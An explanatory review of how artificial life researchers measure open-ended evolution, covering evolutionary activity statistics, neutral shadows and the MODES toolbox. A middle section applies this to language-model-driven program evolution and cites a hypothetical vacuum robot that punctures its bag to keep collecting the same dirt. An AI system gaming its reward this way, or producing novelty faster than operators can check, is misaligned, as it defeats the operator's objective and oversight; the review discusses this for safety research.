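# Measuring open-endedness and detecting runaway novelty in evolving systems

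## What open-ended evolution is and what "runaway" could mean

Open-ended evolution is evolution that keeps producing new adaptations or keeps growing in complexity. The term comes from artificial life, a field that studies lifelike processes by building them, mostly as computer simulations. The standard example is life on Earth, which still produces new species and new ways of living after some four billion years. Most simulated evolution produces a burst of novelty and then stalls. Artificial life researchers have tried to measure this difference between life and simulations since the early 1990s. Their statistics now matter outside the field too, because some AI systems evolve computer programs, and their operators may want to know when a run is developing in a way they did not intend.

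### The parts of an evolving system

A system evolves when it has variation, inheritance and selection. Suppose a computer holds 100 short programs, each a list of instructions. The computer keeps copying programs, and each new copy overwrites an old program, so the population stays at 100. Copies resemble their parents (inheritance), but occasionally a copying error swaps one instruction for another (variation). Programs that add two numbers correctly get more processor time and so leave more copies (selection). After enough copying, most of the population may be able to add, although nobody wrote an adding program.

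Biological terms apply directly to these programs. A program's genotype is its list of instructions, its phenotype is what it does when it runs, and its fitness is the expected number of copies it leaves. An adaptation is a feature that spread because it raised fitness.

Some features spread without being adaptations. If a copying error changes an instruction that the program never reaches, the altered program behaves exactly like its parent and has the same fitness. Its descendants may still replace all the others by chance, with a probability of one in 100 in a population of 100. This kind of change, caused by chance rather than selection, is called drift. A count of new features that spread would include many even in a population that wasn't adapting, so any statistic for adaptive evolution has to account for drift.

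Researchers must also decide what counts as a component, the unit whose persistence they track. *A procedure for testing for Tokyo Type 1 Open-Ended Evolution* (Channon, 2024) lists genes, organisms and species as possible choices. In the example above, a component could be a whole program or a short stretch of instructions. The choice affects the result because every copying error creates a new whole program but leaves most of the short stretches unchanged.

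### Why researchers wanted a test

Biological evolution has produced about a trillion microbial species alone, according to one estimate cited in *An Overview of Open-Ended Evolution* (Packard, Bedau and colleagues, 2019). As far as anyone knows, the mechanisms that produced them are still at work, which is why most scientists believe biological evolution is open-ended.

Four simulations come up often in attempts to reproduce open-ended evolution. Tierra, which the ecologist Thomas Ray built around 1990, is a population of self-copying programs that compete for space in a shared computer memory. Avida, originally by Charles Ofria, Chris Adami and Titus Brown, is a similar system that came later and is more widely used. In Echo, by John Holland, simple agents gather resources, fight, trade and reproduce. In Geb, by Alastair Channon, agents' behaviour depends on evolving neural networks, and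 selection comes from survival and reproduction rather than a score set by the experimenter.

Ray seeded Tierra with one hand-written program, and evolution produced parasites, which borrowed other programs' copying code, and then hyperparasites, which exploited the parasites. But every run eventually produced only neutral variants, according to *Open-Ended Evolution*, a 2016 report by Taylor, Bedau and colleagues on a workshop in York. In a 2017 essay for O'Reilly, Stanley, Lehman and Soros wrote that even the most sophisticated evolutionary algorithms soon run out of new things to find in their search space. According to *An Overview of Open-Ended Evolution*, the artificial life models of 2019 could not match the biosphere's degree of open-endedness, and *Exploring Flow-Lenia Universes with a Curiosity-driven AI Scientist* (2025) still describes complexity plateaus as the usual outcome.

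An evolving system may stall because it has too little memory or time, or because it lacks some ingredient that nobody has identified. Some participants at York thought it sensible to assume that artificial life systems are unbounded by default and only need longer runs and larger worlds. Others were convinced that the systems lacked important enabling conditions. To settle this, researchers need a measure that applies to more than one system and shows whether a given change helped. Dolson, Vostinar and colleagues (2018) say in *The MODES Toolbox* that they built one because researchers need to know when they are getting closer to the goal.

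### The York and Tokyo categories

Participants at the York workshop in July 2015 tried to agree on what a measure of open-ended evolution should detect. They distinguished its hallmarks, which an observer can see in a system's behaviour, from the mechanisms that might explain them, such as a very large space of possible genotypes. They concluded that there are several kinds of open-ended evolution and sorted the hallmarks into two families, ongoing adaptive novelty and ongoing growth of complexity. After a further workshop in Tokyo in 2018, Packard and colleagues regrouped the hallmarks.

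| What the system keeps producing | York category | Tokyo category |
|---|---|---|
| New adaptations | 1(a) | 1 |
| New kinds of entities | 1(b) | 1 |
| Major transitions | 1(c) | 3 |
| Evolution of evolvability | 1(d) | 2 |
| More complex entities | 2(a) | 1 |
| More complex interactions | 2(b) | 1 |
| Semantic evolution | none | 4 |

In a major transition, entities that used to reproduce on their own become parts of a larger whole that reproduces as a unit, as single cells did when they formed multicellular organisms. Evolvability is a population's capacity to evolve, which can itself improve. Semantic evolution is change in what the elements of a system mean. The examples come from human culture and include the shifting use of tags on a photo-sharing site. In the York report, complexity of entities refers to the complexity of the most complex individuals rather than the average, because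 a biosphere full of bacteria may have a very low average however elaborate its animals become.

Open-ended evolution must be ongoing, so one new adaptation, or even one major transition, does not make a system open-ended, although Taylor and colleagues say that producing a single major transition in a simulation would be a considerable achievement. The Tokyo types are unrelated to Bedau, Snyder and Packard's classes 1 to 3, which sort systems by whether their adaptive activity is absent, bounded or unbounded.

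Packard and colleagues merged four York categories into Tokyo type 1 because the categories overlapped. A new kind of entity, for example, may exist only because it has a new adaptation, and it may also be more complex. They define type 1 as the ongoing generation of "interesting" new kinds of entities and interactions, and concede that the word "interesting" makes the category vague and subjective. They needed the word because Arend Hintze had described a very simple system that endlessly generates new entities, all statistically much alike, and few people would call that open-ended in the full sense. Channon replaces the word with a test, under which a new kind of entity is interesting if it contains a new component that persists because of selection rather than chance. The test is workable, but by Channon's own account it misses anything interesting that confers no adaptive advantage.

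Researchers also disagree about whether the definition should include growing complexity. At York, Channon argued against requiring it, because researchers could then not ask whether open-ended evolution causes complexity to grow. *Defining and simulating open-ended novelty* (Banzhaf, Baumgaertner and colleagues, 2016) leaves the question open with a rough definition that requires novelty "and/or" complexity. *Editorial Introduction to the 2024 Special Issue on Open-Ended Evolution* (Channon, Bedau and colleagues, 2024) reports a significant degree of consensus on the hallmarks of open-ended evolution, but rather less on its mechanisms. Researchers still choose the definition that suits their work. For example, *Characterizing Open-Ended Evolution Through Undecidability Mechanisms in Random Boolean Networks* (2025) defines it as continual novelty without fixed or cyclic states, with no requirement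 for complexity.

### Yes or no, more or less, or beyond measurement

*Formal Definitions of Unbounded Evolution and Innovation Reveal Universal Mechanisms* (Adams, Zenil and colleagues, 2016) treats open-endedness as a yes-or-no property. A row of *w* cells, each either 0 or 1, has 2^*w* possible states. If a fixed rule determines each state from the one before, the row must return to an earlier state within 2^*w* steps and then repeat itself. Every isolated, finite, deterministic system has such a limit. Adams and colleagues therefore call part of a larger system unbounded if it goes longer without repeating than an isolated system of its size could. They call it innovative if no isolated system of its size could produce the same history under any fixed rule, and open-ended if it is both unbounded and innovative.

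The definition is exact but can only be checked in small systems. The limit is 1,024 steps for ten cells, which is easy to check, but about 10^30 steps for 100 cells, which is beyond any computer. Adams and colleagues acknowledge this and propose using innovation alone instead, where a higher value makes unboundedness more likely. For any system of realistic size, the yes-or-no criterion therefore becomes a matter of degree in practice.

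Dolson and colleagues think most efforts to label systems as open-ended or not have been unproductive. They prefer to treat open-endedness as a continuum, because a researcher can then change one setting and see which hallmarks respond. The O'Reilly essay also favours degrees but casts doubt on whether any objective scale exists. Its example is bicycle gears, which are an innovation only in a world with hills and for people who want to climb them. In line with this, some later definitions make novelty relative to an observer who tries to predict what comes next.

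Stepney and Hickinbotham, in *On the Open-Endedness of Detecting Open-Endedness* (2024), object to the whole project of measuring open-endedness. Every measure rests on a model of what the system can do, and an open-ended system will sooner or later do something outside that model, which the measure will not cover. Suppose several programs in the population of 100 become so dependent on one another that they can reproduce only as a group. A statistic that counts single programs would miss the group, even though it is the most important thing the run has produced. David Ackley made much the same point about major transitions at York.

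This is a serious objection to any fixed list of components, and it matters for warnings because the behaviour an operator failed to anticipate is the most likely to be missing from the list. Measurement can still be useful. A patent study by Bedau and colleagues, described by Packard and colleagues, partly avoided the problem by using a learning algorithm to identify new clusters of technology as the data came in, so nobody had to name them beforehand. Stepney and Hickinbotham themselves applied several measures to eight long runs of Stringmol, a simulated chemistry whose molecules are small programs. According to the 2024 editorial's summary, they advise starting with general measures and then building specific ones for whatever the system turns out to be doing.

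### Evolution with a language model in the loop

For most of this history, a wrong verdict wasted some of a research group's computer time. The stakes are different now that AI systems run the same loop on useful software. Such a system keeps an archive of programs, picks one or more, and asks a language model for an improved or different version. An automatic evaluator runs and scores the result, and the system stores programs that do well or differ enough from the rest. The language model replaces random copying errors. A random change usually breaks a program, but a language model can add an entire working technique in one step, including one the operator never thought of. Some systems evolve agents, which are programs that use a language model and software tools to carry out tasks, and an agent's code may include the part that rewrites the agent. A long run can generate more code than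 its operator will ever read. In *Open-Endedness Is Essential for Artificial Superhuman Intelligence*, Hughes and colleagues (2024) expected open-ended systems built on such models to become an increasingly safety-critical area of research.

### Three meanings of "runaway"

An operator who fears that such a run will "run away" could mean any of three things, each of which can happen without the others.

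One meaning of "runaway" is unbounded growth, in which some quantity, such as the number of adaptations, has no ceiling. The York report gives a trivial example, a population of bit strings (rows of 0s and 1s) in an environment that favours longer strings. If the longest string gains one bit per generation, its length will eventually exceed any given number. But the growth never speeds up, and longer strings are what the operator asked for. Unbounded growth can even slow down. In the Long-Term Evolution Experiment, Richard Lenski's laboratory has kept twelve populations of the bacterium *E. coli* evolving since 1988. A power law best fits their rising fitness. It has no ceiling, but each further gain takes longer than the last.

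"Runaway" could also mean accelerating growth. If strings are fixed at 20 bits and the number of different strings a run has tried doubles every generation, starting from one, it reaches 32,768 after 15 generations. The growth looks explosive, but it stops for good five generations later, when the run has tried all 1,048,576 possible strings. The operator has no reason to worry about this growth if all the strings are harmless.

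The remaining meaning is out-of-scope behaviour, a capability or behaviour outside what the operator intended or allowed. Ecoffet, Clune and Lehman (2020), in *Open Questions in Creating Safe Open-ended AI*, give the example of a robot vacuum cleaner that earns a reward for collecting dirt. It might learn to puncture its own bag and collect the same dirt for ever. A population of controllers that settled on this behaviour would show no growth and no further novelty, so a statistic that measures either would not detect the problem.

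Ecoffet and colleagues also explain why open-ended search may be especially prone to this. They distinguish the experimenter's ideal objective, which includes not causing harm, from the explicit incentives that drive the search. In ordinary optimisation, the incentive is nearly always a direct translation of the objective. In open-ended search, it is often only a guess about which pressures will produce good results. Biological evolution selected only for survival and reproduction, yet it produced human intelligence, as well as people who use birth control to avoid reproducing. Agents that can learn add another gap because they acquire their own incentives, which may match neither the objective nor the pressure that shaped them.

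For oversight purposes, runaway novelty is novelty that continues or speeds up past the point where the operator can foresee or check it. Whether novelty is runaway therefore depends on the operator as well as on the run. A team that can review twenty new programs a day can keep up with a run that produces ten, but it would fall behind from the start if the run produced a thousand a day, even if that rate never increased.

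## Evolutionary activity statistics

Most new components in an evolving population disappear soon after they arise. Those that last usually do so because they help their carriers survive or reproduce, although some last by luck. Evolutionary activity statistics measure how long each component persists and compare the result with what chance alone would produce. A researcher doesn't need to know what a component does, so the same formulas apply to computer programs, simulated animals and fossils.

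### Attaching a counter to each component

Bedau and Packard (1992) introduced the method in *Measurement of Evolutionary Activity, Teleology, and Life*, using a simulated world of 128 by 128 sites in which bugs search for food and die if their supply runs out. Each bug inherits a table of 1,024 rules, one for every pattern of food it can sense around it, and each rule gives a direction and distance to move. Bedau and Packard treated each rule as a gene with a counter that increased by one each time a bug used the rule. Offspring inherited the counters along with the genes, but the counter for a mutated gene restarted at zero.

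Moving used up food, so a rule that bugs kept using had to bring in more food than it used up, or it would disappear from the population. A high use count was therefore good evidence that a rule was useful. Most useless rules disappeared before their counters reached 75, a threshold that Bedau and Packard chose by looking at a plot of the counts. They measured the system's evolutionary activity by the flow of rules past this threshold.

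Usage is easy to count in a simulation of this kind but almost impossible to count in nature, since a fossil does not show how often an animal used a gene. Bedau, Snyder and Packard (1998), in *A Classification of Long-Term Evolutionary Dynamics*, replaced it with something that nearly every record contains, the length of time for which a component has existed. The researcher first decides what to treat as a component, then attaches a counter to each one and adds one to the counter for every time step in which the component exists. In symbols, the increment for component *i* at time *t* is

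Δᵢ(t) = 1 if component *i* exists at time *t*, and 0 otherwise,

and the component's activity is the sum of its increments so far:

aᵢ(t) = Δᵢ(0) + Δᵢ(1) + … + Δᵢ(t) if component *i* exists at time *t*, and 0 otherwise.

An extinct component therefore contributes nothing. If it reappears, its counter resumes from the old value.

Age is a cruder sign of usefulness than usage. A gene can persist in a population for a long time without doing anything, so Channon recommends treating a component as present only while something in the system uses it. The amount added to a component's activity at each step can also vary with the data. Bedau (1999), in *Quantifying the Extent and Intensity of Adaptive Evolution*, mentions adding the component's share of the population, which gives more weight to common components. Age would be useless for patents, because a patent stays on record whether or not anyone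 builds on it, so researchers count citations instead. Skusa and Bedau (2003) extended the method to patents in *Towards a Comparison of Evolutionary Creativity in Biological and Cultural Evolution*. The simple count of time steps remains the usual choice for comparing very different systems.

### Diversity, total, mean and new activity

Suppose that at time 10 a population contains three components. The first has existed since time 1 and has an activity of 10, and the other two have activities of 5 and 2. Bedau and colleagues summarise such a population with four numbers.

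| Statistic | Formula | Value at time 10 |
|---|---|---|
| Diversity, D | number of components present | 3 |
| Total activity, A_cum | sum of all the counters | 10 + 5 + 2 = 17 |
| Mean activity, Ā_cum | total activity ÷ D | 17 ÷ 3 = 5.67 |
| New activity, A_new | sum of the counters between a₀ and a₁, ÷ D | 5 ÷ 3 = 1.67 |

The full names are total cumulative, mean cumulative and new evolutionary activity. New activity is measured within a window of activity values, in this example from a₀ = 4 to a₁ = 6. The lower limit excludes components too young for their survival to be meaningful, and the upper limit excludes those whose survival became meaningful long ago. Only the component with an activity of 5 is within this window.

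If all three components survive another step, their counters are 11, 6 and 3. The total rises by three, one for each component, and new activity becomes 6 ÷ 3 = 2. One step later, the counters are 12, 7 and 4. The second component has left the window and the third has entered it, so new activity is 4 ÷ 3.

Extinction changes the total much more than survival does. Suppose instead that at time 11 the oldest component dies out and a new one arises, leaving counters of 6, 3 and 1. Diversity is still 3, but total activity drops from 17 to 10. A system that constantly produces new components but loses them just as fast will therefore never build up a high total.

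Because new activity is a sum of counter values, its size depends on where the window lies. A component in a window around 200,000 contributes about 40,000 times as much as one in a window around 5. Comparing raw values between systems with different windows therefore makes little sense, and researchers mostly check whether new activity stays above zero.

Bedau describes total and mean activity as measures of the extent of adaptive evolution, or how much adaptive structure a system contains, and new activity as a measure of its intensity, or how fast new structure arrives. Extent keeps growing in a population whose well-adapted components persist unchanged, even though intensity is zero, while a population that keeps replacing one adaptation with another has high intensity but may have very low extent. The kind of open-ended evolution these statistics are meant to detect needs both extent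 and intensity.

### The neutral shadow

None of these formulas distinguishes a component that persists because it is useful from one that persists through drift. To tell them apart, researchers use a neutral shadow, which shows how long components would last if usefulness made no difference.

Bedau and colleagues built a shadow population for Holland's Echo. An Echo agent reproduces once it has collected enough resources to copy its chromosome, so an agent with a good strategy leaves more offspring. The shadow population is little more than a list of creatures and their genotypes. Its creatures have no location, and they don't eat or meet each other.

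The two populations run side by side, and the shadow has no effect on Echo. Whenever an agent is born in Echo, the program picks a parent from the shadow at random, with equal probability. The child inherits the parent's genotype unless a mutation gives it a new one, and mutations occur at the same rate as in Echo. Whenever an agent dies in Echo, the program removes a random creature from the shadow.

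The shadow thus has the same number of births and deaths as the real run, at the same times. It retains some trace of adaptation, because agents that adapt well change the timing of births and deaths in Echo, and the shadow copies that timing. But a genotype's own merits cannot help it survive longer in the shadow. Bedau calls such a model a null hypothesis, which can be compared with the real run to identify the effects of adaptation.

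The shadow also gives a principled way to set the window for new activity. Bedau and colleagues collected all the activity values that occurred over a whole Echo run and plotted how often each value came up, then did the same for the shadow. Low values were more common in the shadow, where good genotypes die as readily as bad ones. High values were more common in Echo, where selection protects the good ones. The two curves cross at some activity a′, and a count of that size is equally likely to have come from either population. The window extends a little to each side:

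a₀ and a₁ = a′ ± 0.05 × (a_max − a′),

where a_max is the highest activity in either population. In one run of five million steps, the curves crossed at about 210,000, which gave a window from 170,000 to 250,000. In a different run, of 100,000 steps, the window was only 6,400 to 6,800. No single threshold would have served for both.

Evidence for adaptation begins at the crossing point but becomes strong only some way past it. The crossing point can also be hard to locate. In *An Ecolab Perspective on the Bedau Evolutionary Statistics* (Standish, 2000), Russell Standish applied the statistics to Ecolab, a mathematical model of competing species, and measured activity by population size instead of age. The curves for the real run and the shadow nearly coincide from 10 to 50 individuals, and Standish set the threshold at 50.

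Finally, Bedau and colleagues subtracted the shadow's mean activity and new activity from Echo's. If the difference was negligible or negative, they treated the adaptive activity as zero, however high the raw figure was.

### Classes 1, 2 and 3

Bedau and colleagues sorted systems by the long-term behaviour of three of these statistics, after correction for chance.

| Class | Adaptive activity | Diversity | New activity | Mean activity |
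|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | none | bounded | zero | zero |
| 2 | bounded | bounded | positive | bounded |
| 3 | unbounded | unbounded | positive | bounded |

"Unbounded" means, roughly, that the highest value so far keeps growing at least in proportion to time. The table omits total activity because it is diversity (the number of components) multiplied by mean activity. In class 3, mean activity levels off while diversity keeps rising, so total activity rises too. For example, if the mean stays at 5 while diversity grows from 100 to 1,000, total activity grows from 500 to 5,000.

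The claim that systems fall into three classes is empirical. Other combinations of the three statistics are possible in principle, and Bedau and colleagues had seen some in their data. But they reported that every system they had observed for long enough and properly corrected with a neutral model ended up in one of the three classes. A class primarily describes one run with one choice of component, so the same system may fall into different classes at other settings or when a researcher counts genes instead of whole genotypes.

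Echo shows how much the settings matter. Bedau and colleagues varied its mutation rate, the probability that neighbouring agents interact, and a metabolic tax, the resources agents lose just by staying alive. They used whole genotypes as components.

With a mutation rate close to zero, Echo contained only one genotype at a time. Its counter went up by one at every step, so the raw mean activity grew without limit. The shadow also contained a single genotype, and its counter rose at the same rate, so the difference between the two was zero and Echo was in class 1. Without the shadow, the rising curve could have been mistaken for accumulating adaptation.

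With a mutation rate close to one, almost every child had a unique genotype, so successful genotypes had no chance to spread. Echo and its shadow again looked alike, and Echo was again in class 1. The same happened at moderate mutation rates when the interaction probability and the tax were both very low. In a typical run with an interaction probability of 0.05 and a tax of 0.01, new activity was zero and mean activity was about the same as in the shadow.

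Echo showed adaptation between these extremes. With a mutation rate between 0.0001 and 0.1, an interaction probability between 0.5 and 1, and a tax between 0.15 and 0.4, both new and mean activity were clearly higher in Echo than in the shadow. Diversity stayed bounded at every setting, so these runs belonged to class 2 and no run reached class 3.

For comparison, Bedau and colleagues used two catalogues of fossils, which list when families of organisms first and last appear. Michael Benton's covers 7,111 families from all kingdoms of life, and Jack Sepkoski's covers 3,358 families of marine animals. The data start with the Cambrian period, more than 500 million years ago, because earlier fossils are too scarce. Diversity drops suddenly at mass extinctions but rises over the whole period, while new families keep appearing and mean activity stays bounded. The fossil record was the only system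 in the study to reach class 3.

This agreed with an earlier comparison by the same group. Bedau, Snyder and colleagues (1998), in *A Comparison of Evolutionary Activity in Artificial Evolving Systems*, had found that total activity rose over time in the fossil record but not in two artificial systems, the bug world and Evita, a population of self-copying programs similar to Tierra.

The fossil result is less well supported than the Echo result because nobody can run a neutral shadow of life on Earth. Bedau and colleagues argued that none was necessary, because a badly adapted family would probably die out before it left any fossils. They therefore counted every family in the record as adaptive and placed the window for new activity at the bottom of the range. Channon says researchers generally accept this argument for fossils, though it does not apply to systems that record every failure.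 The comparison between Echo and the biosphere is still uneven, because it compares genotypes measured against a neutral shadow with families measured without one.

The rise in diversity may also have other explanations. Recent rocks have left more fossils than ancient ones, a bias that palaeontologists call the pull of the present and that Bedau and colleagues acknowledged. Standish pointed to the break-up of the supercontinent Pangaea. Ecologists have found that the number of species in a region grows roughly as its area to the power 0.3. By that rule, six separate continents of equal size, with almost no migration between them, would support 6^0.7, or about 3.5, times as many species as a single continent with the same total area. Standish calls this a back-of-the-envelope calculation, but the effect would account for a significant part of the growth in diversity since the Permian period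 without any change in how evolution works.

### When one component inflates the mean

Total activity can also grow without bound if diversity stays fixed while the activity of each component keeps rising. Bedau and colleagues mentioned this possibility in a footnote but had never observed it. Channon needed to allow for it when testing Geb, which held at most 400 agents with at most 20 neurons each. A world that small cannot hold an ever-growing number of components, so it could never qualify for class 3 as first defined, however much novelty it produced. *Passing the ALife test* (Channon, 2001) therefore divides the class into three.

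| Subclass | Diversity | New activity | Mean activity |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3a | unbounded | positive | bounded |
| 3b | bounded | positive | unbounded |
| 3c | unbounded | positive | unbounded |

Subclass 3a is the original class 3. Small systems can qualify for subclass 3b, but it has a serious fault. Channon pointed out in the same paper that a single component that never disappears is enough to make the mean unbounded.

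Suppose a population always contains three components. One is present from the start and stays forever, perhaps because no agent can reproduce without it. The other two are constantly replaced, and none of the replacements lasts more than ten steps. The mean activity is at least 1,000 ÷ 3, or about 333, after 1,000 steps, and at least 333,333 after a million. It grows for as long as the run continues, but all of the growth comes from the permanent component. If some of the short-lived components last just long enough to enter the window, new activity is also positive, and the system qualifies for class 3b even though it has retained no component that arose after the first step.

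To fix this, Channon uses the median, the middle value when the counters are sorted by size. In this example, two of the three counters never exceed 10, so the median never does, however long the run. An unbounded median requires at least half of the components present to have high and rising counts. Channon's later procedure classifies a system as unbounded only if new activity is positive and both total and median activity are unbounded.

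The median alone is not a sufficient test of whether evolution has stopped. If every component in a population stopped changing, all the counters would rise together, and so would the median. Only new activity shows that evolution has stopped, because it falls to zero once the last component has passed through the window.

### A class for systems that have stopped inventing

A population that adapts and then freezes did not fit any of the three classes of 1998. Its diversity is bounded and its new activity is zero, as in class 1, but its mean activity keeps growing. When mutation continues but selection rejects every mutant, genotypes in the shadow still come and go, so the real run's activity increasingly exceeds the shadow's. In Echo at a mutation rate of zero, the shadow freezes too, and subtracting its activity from the real run's leaves nothing.

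Bedau added a class for this case. According to Standish, he did so in the talk that accompanied the 1998 paper. Standish describes the new class in a table as "unbounded, uncreative", and Bedau (2004), in *Artificial life illuminates human hyper-creativity*, explains it as the class of systems in which evolution has created adaptations but is no longer creating any. It became class 2, and the later classes each moved up by one.

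| What the system does | Number in 1998 | Later number |
|---|---|---|
| Creates no adaptations | 1 | 1 |
| Keeps old adaptations but creates no new ones | none | 2 |
| Creates new adaptations, with a bounded total | 2 | 3 |
| Creates new adaptations, with a growing total | 3 | 4 |

Ecolab gives an example. At low mutation rates it quickly shed the species that could not survive and settled into a stable ecology. Diversity then stayed constant while activity grew without bound, which is the pattern of the new class. (The abstract of Standish's paper assigns the classes to mutation rates differently from the main text, but the description of the runs fits this reading.)

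Channon kept the 1998 class numbers and put every system without new activity in class 1, because such systems have no significant new components. The difference does not affect tests of open-endedness, which these systems fail either way, but it matters to anyone who wants to know why a system failed. A population that never adapted needs a different remedy from one that adapted and then stopped. The numbering can also confuse readers, because "class 3" means unbounded activity in some papers and bounded activity in others.

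### Keeping the shadow close to the run

Channon also criticized the use of the shadow as a baseline. The two populations start out alike, but selection acts only on the real one, so after millions of steps they may have little in common. The real population is probably clustered around genotypes that work well, so a mutation there has a fair chance of producing another successful component. The same mutation is less likely to do so in the shadow, where components are more scattered. The difference in activity between the two populations then reflects their past divergence as well as current selection.

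The fixed window had a related problem. In one Geb run, the 1998 method put the crossing point at about 142,000, but by the end of the run components in the shadow commonly reached that level by chance. Channon raised the window to 280,000–320,000, so that less than 3.5 per cent of the shadow's activity in the last million steps lay above the window's lower edge.

Channon introduced a more thorough repair in *Improving and still passing the ALife test* and describes it in full in *Unbounded Evolutionary Dynamics in a System of Agents*. The program takes a snapshot of the real population at regular intervals, every 1,000 steps in Geb. Immediately after each snapshot, it overwrites the shadow with an exact copy of the real population, including the counters. The shadow then evolves under random selection until the next snapshot, so it never has time to diverge far from the real population.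 Each interval shows what would have happened to that population if selection had been random.

Resetting rules out the old way of subtracting. Since the shadow keeps receiving the real run's counters, its total, mean and median rise along with the real ones, and comparing the totals shows very little. Channon therefore subtracts at the level of single components. At each snapshot, a component's normalised increment is its increment in the real run minus its increment in the shadow:

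Δᵢᴺ(t) = Δᵢᴿ(t) − Δᵢˢ(t).

Suppose that components A, B and C were all present at the last snapshot, when the program reset the shadow.

| Component | Present in the real run now | Present in the shadow now | Change in its counter |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | yes | no | +1 |
| B | yes | yes | 0 |
| C | no | yes | −1 |

Component A gains a point because it survived under selection but not under random choice. Component B survived under both and gains nothing, because selection made no visible difference to it. Component C loses a point because it survived only under random choice. While C is absent from the real run, its activity counts as zero, but its counter keeps the deduction, which applies if C returns. The normalised total, mean and median are then calculated from these counters as before.

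B may still be valuable, because a component with many copies can survive a short spell of random selection whether or not it is useful. If the program reset the shadow every few steps, few components would have time to die out, and nearly all increments would cancel. If it waited too long between resets, the shadow would drift again. Channon checked that even the components with the highest activity often vanished from Geb's shadow within 1,000 steps, which suggests that the interval was long enough. A much shorter interval would require counters that respond to the number of copies.

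The crossing point no longer works as a threshold either, so Channon replaced it with one based on symmetry. A component that makes no difference to survival is as likely to outlast its copy in the shadow as to be outlasted by it, so its counter should drift up and down around zero. The most negative count in a run shows how far chance can lower a counter, and chance should be able to raise one about as far. The threshold is therefore the most negative count with its sign reversed. In twenty Geb runs no counter fell as low as −30, and Channon used 30 for all of them.

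A component counts as new only at the snapshot where it first reaches the threshold. This rule replaces the upper limit of the old window. Normalised counters can fall as well as rise, so a component might otherwise stay inside a window indefinitely and count as new throughout.

Resetting the shadow and subtracting component by component can change the conclusion in either direction. With the original shadow, median activity in Geb grew in both the real run and the shadow, and the difference between them did not clearly grow. With both changes, the normalised median grew without apparent bound, and Geb stayed in class 3b.

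As Channon recounts in describing the later procedure, Stout and Spector tried to fool the repaired scheme in 2005 with deliberately unlifelike systems. These included populations that changed only by drift, had a fixed goal, or had a goal that changed at regular intervals. The scheme classified none of them as unbounded. Stout and Spector considered the component-by-component subtraction particularly important to this success because it prevents false results when the real run and the shadow diverge by chance.

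### Measuring activity without a shadow

A resetting shadow takes a lot of work to build and a lot of computation to run. Channon's two sets of twenty Geb runs, with their shadows, took about three years on a single 1 GHz processor. Some researchers therefore look for a less demanding way to remove the effects of chance. The MODES toolbox, for example, uses a persistence filter, which counts a genome only if it still has descendants a set number of generations later.

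Another option is the non-neutral activity of Droop and Hickinbotham, which *Flow-Lenia* (2025) applies to a simulated world where patches of matter carry their own rules of behaviour. One component in this world is one set of rules, and *pᵢ* is the share of all matter that carries it. The increment is

Δᵢ(t) = (pᵢ(t) − pᵢ(t−1))² if the share has risen, and 0 otherwise.

A component whose share stays constant adds nothing to this measure, so it cannot inflate the result as it inflates the mean. Squaring also gives small fluctuations very little weight. If a component's share rises from 10 to 30 per cent between two measurements, it adds 0.2², or 0.04.

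The result depends on how often the researcher measures the shares. With an extra measurement halfway, at 20 per cent, the same rise would have added 0.1² + 0.1², or only 0.02. *Exploring Flow-Lenia Universes with a Curiosity-driven AI Scientist* warns that its values depend on the sampling interval for this reason. The formula measures how much successful change is going on but, unlike comparison with a shadow, it does not separate adaptation from luck. In a small population, drift may take a useless component from 10 to 30 per cent, which adds just as much as the same rise in a useful one.

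Subtracting a shadow can make activity that looked open-ended turn out to be bounded. In *A speciation simulation that partly passes open-endedness tests*, De Pinho and Sinapayen (2026) examined the Tree of Life Simulation, in which agents on a grid eat one another and reproduce by cloning. They used single values of inherited traits, such as a speed of 3, as components and ran the simulation 20 times for two million steps each. Raw total activity appeared unbounded in eight runs, bounded in four and unclear in eight. After they subtracted a resetting shadow component by component, total and median activity were bounded in all 20 runs, and new activity was almost always zero.

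De Pinho and Sinapayen judged the curves by eye, and they note that measuring whole agents or species instead of trait values might give a different result. The normalised totals fell below zero, so many trait values must have done worse under selection than under random choice. Channon's threshold assumes that the most negative counter belongs to a component that makes no difference to survival, but here it may well have belonged to a harmful trait value that mutation kept bringing back. The threshold would then be higher than necessary and could hide some real adaptations, so the finding of zero new activity calls for some caution. The threshold does not affect the total or the median, which were bounded in every run.

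## The MODES toolbox

To build a neutral shadow, a researcher has to find every point in a simulation where selection acts and replace it with a random choice. This requires new code for every system, and in some systems selection is hard to isolate. Dolson and colleagues wanted measures that need no such code and can be compared across systems. Their MODES toolbox (Measurements of Open-ended Dynamics in Evolving Systems) instead uses a population's family tree, which most simulations can record easily. According to the online encyclopedia of the International Society for Artificial Life, MODES and evolutionary activity statistics are the two main suites of measures for open-ended evolution.

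MODES measures change, novelty, complexity and ecology with one number each, and the four form a hierarchy. A population cannot produce anything new without changing, and it cannot keep growing more complex or diverse unless new genomes keep appearing. If complexity stops growing, a researcher can therefore check whether novelty, or even change, had already stopped. Major transitions come next in the hierarchy because they usually combine complex and varied individuals into a larger whole. The toolbox has no measure for them, and Dolson and colleagues invited others to contribute one.

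### The persistence filter

Mutation constantly produces genomes that work badly and soon die out. If a measure counted them, a population that was going nowhere would look inventive. MODES removes most of them with its persistence filter. The whole procedure has five steps:

1. At generation A, give every organism its own label.
2. Let the population evolve for *t* generations, with offspring inheriting their parents' labels.
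3. At generation A + *t*, see which labels remain. The organisms that originally carried them are the persistent ones.
4. Take the genomes of those organisms, as they were at generation A, and strip out every position that does not contribute to fitness.
5. Compute the four measures from what is left.

Suppose the population contains 100 programs and *t* is 100. If only three of the original labels remain after 100 generations, the measures for generation A include only those three programs. The measures also lag, because nobody can tell which programs will have lasting descendants until the 100 generations have passed. During a live run, the newest figures describe the population as it was *t* generations ago.

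A researcher can still take measurements more often than every *t* generations. Each snapshot then has its own waiting period, and these periods overlap.

### How long to wait

The right value of *t* depends on what the filter should remove. Harmful mutants usually disappear within a few generations, so a small *t* is enough to filter them out. Channon had already used the equivalent of *t* = 1 in Geb to ignore components that appeared in one snapshot but not in the one before.

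Neutral mutants, which are no better or worse than their parents, last much longer. Coalescence theory, a branch of population genetics, shows how much longer. In an asexual population of constant size *N* with no selection, lineages die out by chance until every living individual descends from one member of the original population. Dolson and colleagues call the time this takes the coalescence time, and it averages about 2*N* generations.

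The figure comes from tracing ancestors backwards. Any two individuals have the same parent with probability 1/*N*, so their lines of ancestry take *N* generations on average to meet. Among *k* lines there are *k*(*k* − 1)/2 pairs, so the first meeting takes only 2*N*/(*k*(*k* − 1)) generations on average. Adding up these waits as the number of lines falls from *N* to one gives

2*N*/(*N*(*N* − 1)) + … + 2*N*/(3 × 2) + 2*N*/(2 × 1) = 2*N*(1 − 1/*N*).

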